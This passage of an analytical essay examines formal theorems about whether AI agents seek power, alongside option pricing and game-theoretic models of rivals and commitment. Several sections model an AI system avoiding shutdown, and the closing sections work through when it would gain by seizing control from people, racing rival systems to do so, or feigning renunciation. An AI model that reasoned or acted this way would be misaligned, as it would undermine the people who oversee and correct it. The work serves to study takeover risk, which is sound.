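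Relabeling outcomes weakens the prediction. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes the first of these, so going down gives more power in the third sense. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, agents with the opposite preference go down, and the two groups are equally common. The other lottery from going down only helps agents that would have gone down anyway.

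Tarsney argues that the first two relations cover several familiar instrumental goals, with some idealization. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it keeps the lottery it would have had if destroyed and can choose from others too. An agent that gets free information can ignore it. More money or energy may extend what an agent can do in every direction. But most real choices close off some lotteries and open others, so neither relation ranks them.

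### Two positions that no ranking can settle

Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions if the ranking has to predict what random agents choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, but four are enough to illustrate it.

One position lets the agent rule out an outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other position lets it favor an outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the rest have 1/6 each. Consider two kinds of agent:

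| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can favor one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with every outcome but one (utilities 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney's conditions allow one distribution in which nearly every agent is of the first kind and another in which nearly every agent is of the second. Whichever position a ranking puts higher, nearly every agent chooses the lower one under one of these distributions. Ranking the positions as equal doesn't help, because equal positions should attract equal numbers of agents under both distributions.

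One natural measure of power that Tarsney considers is the highest probability an agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. The two positions both score 31/48 on this measure, but an agent of either kind clearly prefers one to the other.

An agent prefers ruling out one outcome to favoring one when its two middle utilities add up to more than its highest and lowest. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, half of all agents prefer each position, and both give an average expected utility of 0.6. The distribution doesn't have to be extreme to make one position better on average. Squaring the utilities makes most outcomes poor, and favoring one is then better, by 0.444 to 0.422. If we take square roots, so that most outcomes are good, ruling one out is better, by 0.753 to 0.741.

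### Which options can we rank without weights?

We can also compare some options without any weights. A call with a strike of 90 pays at least as much as a call with a strike of 100 whatever the asset's final price, so it can't cost less in a market without arbitrage. Inclusion works the same way, with goals in place of outcomes. If one set of lotteries contains another, the larger set is at least as good for the agent whatever its goal.

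Ranking other pairs of options requires weighting the outcomes. The earlier call on an asset that ends at 120 or 80 costs 10 when the asset costs 100. A put with the same strike, which pays 20 if the asset ends at 80, also costs 10. If the asset costs 90, the call costs 5 and the put costs 15. The asset's price determines which option is worth more, but we have no similar price for determining whether ruling out an outcome is worth more than favoring one.

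The parallel is also limited because arbitrage enforces the bounds on option prices, while inclusion predicts an agent's behavior only if the agent chooses well.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but finds that much less can be predicted about its choices. He assumes that the desirability of each way the world could go is independent of the others and distributed symmetrically around the same average. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. The agent may also care how an outcome comes about. One that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to take time off to seize resources, even if doing so would help later.

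These even odds apply to complete plans, and many plans can begin with the same move. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize or wait for a later one. If there are five prizes and their values are independent and identically distributed, each prize is equally likely to be the best, so the agent waits four times in five because four of the five plans begin with waiting. Gallow therefore accepts that random desires favor choices that leave more choices for later. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards preserving one's present desires.

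But an agent that favors later choices may still risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay alive for certain, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and get further choices if it survives. In a simple version, suppose survival leads to a choice of ten outcomes, and all utilities, including that of dying, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Roulette then has an average expected utility of $\tfrac16\times\tfrac12+\tfrac56\times\tfrac{10}{11}=0.84$, against 0.5 for the safe option, and the agent plays 84% of the time. This depends on treating death as an outcome like any other, which an agent with unfinished projects might not do. Still, it shows that a preference for open choices doesn't imply self-preservation without some assumption about the agent's goals.

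Gallow also objects that some definitions of power guarantee that it is valuable. An ability gained without giving anything up is never a disadvantage, but the same is true of a birthday candle. Tarsney replies that his results are still informative because they show when an agent would take a risk to get more power. His reply seems right for the interior version, although the agent must first find a choice that offers more power at some risk.

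### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. With enough states, Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the symmetry theorems most permutations favor going there. If Dreamland has ten states and the right-hand room has two, a patient agent with independent and identically distributed rewards prefers Dreamland five times in six.

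If that prediction is right, designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But it may be wrong because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want and an equally doubtful reason to expect them to avoid shutdown.

Market weights keep the same total when we describe a future in more detail. In the corn village, a bushel delivered only after a good harvest costs 0.25 bushels today. If the villagers distinguished ten kinds of good harvest, they could buy a bushel for each kind separately, and the ten prices would still add up to 0.25. Permutation counts have no such total to preserve, so they can change when we add detail to the description of the same future.

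Thorstad also doubts that a capable agent could easily have had permuted values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Because he could commit many other crimes against her, most permutations of his values favor some crime, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal. The same might be true of an AI system that can learn values from reasonably good training. Even if such a system did avoid shutdown, that would not establish that it wanted to disempower people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense.

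### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's main reply to the limits of his results concerns agents that could gain almost complete control. An agent with *absolute power* can bring about any outcome with certainty, and every agent finds this at least as good as any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as good. In the four-outcome example, suppose an agent could give any one outcome a 97% probability and each of the other three 1%. An agent that wants only one outcome would get 0.97, compared with 1/2 from favoring one. An agent content with all but one would get 0.99, only 0.01 less than it gets from ruling one out.

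This restores most of the ranking but doesn't show what an agent would risk. Suppose an agent can favor one outcome and could try for absolute power, but failure would bring its worst outcome. If it wants only one outcome, it should try when its chance of success is above 1/2. If it is content with all but one, it needs a chance above 5/6. If it could already rule out the outcome it dislikes, it should never take the risk. Tarsney accepts that agents may not seek power if they expect to do well without it or if seeking it has drawbacks. He also accepts that his results may predict little where nobody can get close to absolute power.

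### From optimal agents to trained ones

In 2023, Turner judged that his early account of these theorems was technically correct but practically irrelevant to making AI systems safe, because it was unrealistic about what reward does in training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) had already noted that reward changes a network during training, but the trained network won't necessarily try to maximize reward.

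Their paper drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It considers any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training process that takes a reward function and produces an agent. Suppose for every setting that leads to result A, there are $n$ permutations of it that lead to a result in set B, with no overlap between the permuted settings. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and each setting assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. Two of the six assignments make death the best outcome, and four make one of the fruits best.

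An agent that always picks the ghost can't be redirected, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the theorem covers an agent that ignores its settings and picks among the three at random. That agent survives two times in three, but choosing at random isn't seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect, since people want systems they can aim at many tasks. The theorem would then apply to more systems, but we still wouldn't know which settings developers will use.

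Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrow the set of goals to the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach either the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

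Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't get back to any state it visited in training. Its behavior in training gives no information about the rewards in the new states, so permuting those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent can reach $n$ states that it can revisit often enough, then avoiding shutdown is the better option under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals for which one option is strictly better, or at least 10 out of 11 when there are ten such states.

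The result depends heavily on how Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown. Their agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, whereas the agent in the two-room example receives it at every step. If Thorstad's shutdown-seeking agent received it only once, shutting down would be worth 2.7 to it instead of 27. Going left would still be worth 16.2, so it would avoid shutdown too. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, so carrying on can never be worse than getting nothing.

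Krakovna and Kramar's proof also requires shutdown to be new to the agent. If developers had included the same shutdown state in training, its reward would no longer be free to vary, and the proof would fail. To turn a share of goals into a probability, they assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit the agent's training. Training may instead favor simple goals, or goals close to what the developers asked for.

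Researchers could estimate the missing weights for a given training method by training many agents with it and recording what they choose in new situations. If 70% of the agents were content with all outcomes but one, and the rest wanted only one outcome, we would expect 70% to choose the position that lets them rule out an outcome. Those weights might not hold for agents trained another way.

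## Other agents: no contract, no counterparty, and rivals who move first

A position that gives an agent many choices may be worth little if others can take those choices away. The holder of a listed option faces little of this risk. The writer has taken a premium and must deliver, and the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) acts as the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. OCC also collects deposits from its members to back what they owe. Most holders trade too little to move the price of the underlying. An agent that shares its world with other agents can't count on any of these conditions.

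### Options that nobody guarantees

A call with a strike of 100, on an asset that ends at 130 or 70 with even odds, pays 15 on average. If accidents cancelled half of such calls at random, the average would be 7.5. If the writer could cancel the call at will, it would pay nothing, because the writer would cancel whenever the asset ended at 130. An agent that treats the loss of an opportunity as random may therefore overvalue the opportunity. For example, people who let an AI system use their data center are most likely to want it back when computing power is scarce, which is also when the system would gain most from using it.

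The missing premium also matters, because the premium is why a writer accepts the other side of an option. Suppose an agent gets the same option for free, and somebody else loses whatever the agent gains. That person loses 15 on average, has received nothing in return, and would pay up to 15 to get rid of the option. The more such an option is worth to the agent, the harder others will try to cancel it.

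Even plain ownership depends on what others expect. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes two players who each either claim an asset worth 99 or defer. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If everyone expects player 1 to claim, player 2 does best to defer, and player 1 gets the 99. The reverse is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player claims with 99% probability and gets zero on average. Myerson interprets this as a society with ill-defined property rights. The asset is the same in all three cases, so an agent that counts the resources within its reach without considering who expects to have them could be off by their entire value.

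### Exercise that moves the price

Exercising an option can change the value of the underlying asset. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) models firms that can add capacity at any time, with each addition lowering the price they all receive. Suppose 100 units of capacity earn 10 each per year, and the price halves if capacity quadruples. Adding 300 units would then bring in 1,500 a year, not the 3,000 implied by today's price, and the owners of the original 100 units would lose 500 a year. A firm that owned those units too would gain only 1,000 a year.

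An agent that bought a large share of the world's computing power would push up the price of the rest. Its actions would also give others information. If an AI system uses a security flaw to get into one network, people may find the flaw and fix it everywhere. Exercising that one option may therefore eliminate the system's options to enter many other networks.

### Rivals and the value of waiting

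The project that costs 100 and will turn out to be worth 160 or 60 gains 10 on average if a firm invests today and 30 if it waits. Now let two firms have the same opportunity, with room for only one. If both try to invest at once, a coin toss decides who gets the project, and the loser pays nothing. One firm's average gain is then:

| | Rival invests today | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Invest today | 5 | 10 |
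| Wait | 0 | 15 |

With two firms, each should wait or rush according to what it expects the other to do. With four firms, waiting together brings only 7.5 each, so any of them would rather take the 10 today. All four rush, and each gets 2.5. Together they gain 10 instead of 30, so competition eliminates the whole value of waiting, although the project is still profitable.

If firms can move even earlier, competition can eliminate that profit too. Say a charging station is worth 100. Building it costs 120 now, and the cost falls by 10 a year until it reaches 40. Ignoring interest and lost income, a firm with no rival waits eight years and gains 60. If it has a rival and there is room for only one station, a firm that waits that long will lose the spot. If the rival plans to build when the cost is 60, the firm can build just before then, but the rival can reason the same way. One of them ends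 up building after two years, when the cost is 100 and the gain is zero.

The loser gets nothing in this example, but suppose it can later build on a second site and gain 30. Neither firm will then build before the cost falls to 70, because until then it is better to come second. Both end up with 30. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, found this equalizing effect for two firms and showed that it need not hold for more. The "just before" step in the argument is hard to make exact in continuous time. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, supports it by dividing time into periods. There is then exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and as the periods shrink, its outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's, with each firm equally likely to go first.

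In 2002 Steven Grenadier studied firms that can expand little by little. An extra unit of capacity earns the market price but lowers the price on the firm's other units, and a firm with a small market share bears less of that loss. With $n$ equal firms, and demand that rises by $\gamma$ percent when the price falls by 1%, firms expand when the yearly income per unit reaches

$$p_n=\frac{n\gamma}{n\gamma-1}\,p^*,$$

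where $p^*$ is the threshold under perfect competition. Take a unit that costs 100, with 4% interest, 20% volatility, no expected growth in demand and $\gamma=1.5$. Then $p^*$ is 8.

| Firms | Expand when a unit earns | Value of a new unit at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 300 |
| 2 | 12 | 150 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 115 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 107 |
| Very many | 8 | 100 |

In the last row, a unit that earns 8 a year is worth only 100, although 8 a year forever would be worth 200 at 4% interest. The unit is worth less because its income can fall, while later expansion keeps that income from rising above 8.

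Grenadier's firms commit to their plans and don't react to each other. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, point out that if the firms could react, any of them could invest sooner and take the growth the others were waiting for. They describe an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth zero, so even two firms would expand at 8.

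Steg calls this outcome a "preemption trap" but also finds equilibria that avoid it, in which the threshold for expanding falls as the larger firm grows. For instance, both firms might expand at 10 while the larger one has 20 units, but at 9 once it has 40. A firm that grabs extra capacity then makes its rival expand sooner, which lowers its own future income, so it holds back. This requires no contract, but each firm must be able to see what the other has built.

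### When rivals do not rush

The erosion is complete only when rivals are evenly matched, know it, and lose everything by coming second. In the charging-station example, suppose the rival always pays 20 more than the firm to build. The rival breaks even when the firm's cost is 80, so the firm can wait until just before then and gain 20. A head start can have a similar effect. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that an arbitrarily small lead can be enough to make rivals give up, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader.

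Firms also wait longer when they doubt that their rival can build. If each firm is 70% sure that the other can't, it can expect a profit of at least $0.7\times60=42$ by waiting for the lowest cost. It won't build for less than that, so neither firm builds until the cost has fallen to 58.

If coming second is better than coming first, competition causes delay instead of haste. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, model two firms that would share a new market equally, where the first to enter pays at least twice as much as the second because it has to learn everything from scratch. Each hopes that the other will go first. In their symmetric equilibrium, once the market is attractive enough, each firm enters at a yearly rate equal to

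$$\frac{\text{income after entry}-\text{interest on the first mover's cost}}{\text{first mover's cost}-\text{second mover's cost}}.$$

Suppose entry costs 100 for the first firm and 40 for the second, interest is 5%, and each firm would earn 11 a year. Waiting a year forgoes 6 in income after interest, and entering second saves 60, so each firm enters at a rate of $6/60$, or 10% a year. While income stays at that level, the market stays empty for another five years on average, although either firm would profit by entering.

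Rivals usually reduce an option's value, but they can make its holder act too early or too late. Treating rivals as a constant yearly risk of losing the opportunity can't capture this because, as the survey *Strategic investment under uncertainty* points out, it doesn't explain why rivals enter.

### Fewer moves, better result

Other agents can also make it worthwhile to give up a choice. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth \$20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit \$5,000 if he pays more than \$16,000. Any higher price would leave him with a loss, so the seller can take \$16,000 or nothing. The bet helps the buyer because it removes his freedom to give in to a higher price.

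Schelling also mentions two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one. Give the outcomes some numbers, with truck A's payoff first:

| | B drives on | B backs up |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A backs up** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If nothing settles who should give way, each driver in the symmetric equilibrium goes on with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of 1.33. Now suppose A's reverse gear breaks, and B can see that it has. B's best reply is to back up, which gives A 4 and B 1. A gets more than either driver did before, even though A now has only one move and B still has two.

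The rule that an extra alternative never hurts applies to a lone agent, but here B reacts to what B thinks A can do. If B were going to drive on regardless, A would get 1 with a reverse gear and 0 without it. A reverse gear that B didn't know about would do A no harm, but B's mistaken belief that A had one would hurt A as much as a real gear would.

For the same reason, a commitment has to be visible. If B doesn't know A's gear is broken, B still drives on two times in three, and A averages 1.33. If both gears break, both drivers get 0. Schelling warns of this kind of stalemate. He also warns that contracts may bind less than they seem to. For example, the seller of the house could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet.

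Exercising an option early can also be a commitment, since a rival that sees a finished factory may decide not to build one. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* describes this influence on rivals as a well-established idea in the study of competition. A firm that considers only the value of waiting would overlook this effect.

### When one agent's options are another's losses

Tarsney gives an example in which everyone has complete power at once. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any toppings another suggested, so each can bring about any outcome. When agents want different things and won't defer, Tarsney argues, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others.

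Whether power is rivalrous depends on both goals and resources. People and an AI system can both fully control its off switch if they always agree about when it should shut down, but if they disagree even occasionally, one side's control limits the other's. Knowledge is often less rivalrous than hardware. An agent that learns a better way to design batteries leaves everyone else free to use the same method, but one that learns how to break a lock makes anyone who relies on that lock less secure.

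When only one agent can use an option, the loser may lose far more than the winner gains. Suppose end states have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that already has ten and takes an eleventh raises its expected best reward by 1/132. If the previous holder had only two, losing one lowers its expected best reward by 1/6, which is 22 times as much. An agent with plenty of options has little to gain from taking another, so a small penalty or a modest payment could stop it. But that assumes the extra end state is no better than the rest. If the agent knows that another agent holds its favorite outcome, diminishing returns won't deter it from taking that outcome.

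### AI agents and people

Option value gives an AI system a reason to want access to resources, but not necessarily a reason to deprive people of them. It leads to conflict only if the system and people can't both have the same options, and the system expects to do better by taking them than by sharing, buying or asking. In that case, the presence of others changes the earlier conclusion about waiting.

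For the AI system in the earlier example, trying to seize control at once was worth 10 more on average than cooperating with people, and waiting to learn whether it would succeed was worth 30 more. Suppose a rival system might seize control first and leave this one with 60, rather than the 100 it would get from cooperating. If the chance of that is $q$, waiting gains $30(1-q)-40q$ over cooperating, which is less than 10 once $q$ passes 29%. If the system would lose only the opportunity to seize control, and could still get the 100 from cooperating, waiting would be better until $q$ reached 67%. A race between AI systems could therefore bring forward an attempt that option value alone would have delayed. If a failed attempt left a system worse off and later challengers could learn from it, each system might instead wait for another to go first.

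People can move first too, and a system that expects this may gain by giving up the option to seize control. Suppose an attempt is equally likely to fail, leaving the system with 0, or succeed, leaving it with 120. Attempting at once is worth 60, so the system prefers to cooperate for 100. Waiting to learn whether an attempt would succeed, and cooperating if it wouldn't, is worth 110. But if there is more than a 9% chance that people will shut it down while it waits, also leaving it with 0, it does better to make itself visibly unable to attempt a takeover, provided that people then let it carry on. This wouldn't work with the earlier figures, because an immediate attempt was worth 110 and giving up the option would leave only 100.

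Such a bargain requires that people can check that the system has really given up the option, and that the system can trust them not to shut it down anyway. No clearing house guarantees either promise. Myerson's ownership game suggests that shared expectations can sometimes replace a court, since player 2 leaves the asset alone when she expects player 1 to claim it. But she does so only because a fight would leave her worse off. If she became strong enough to win and gain from the fight, she would claim the asset whatever anyone expected.
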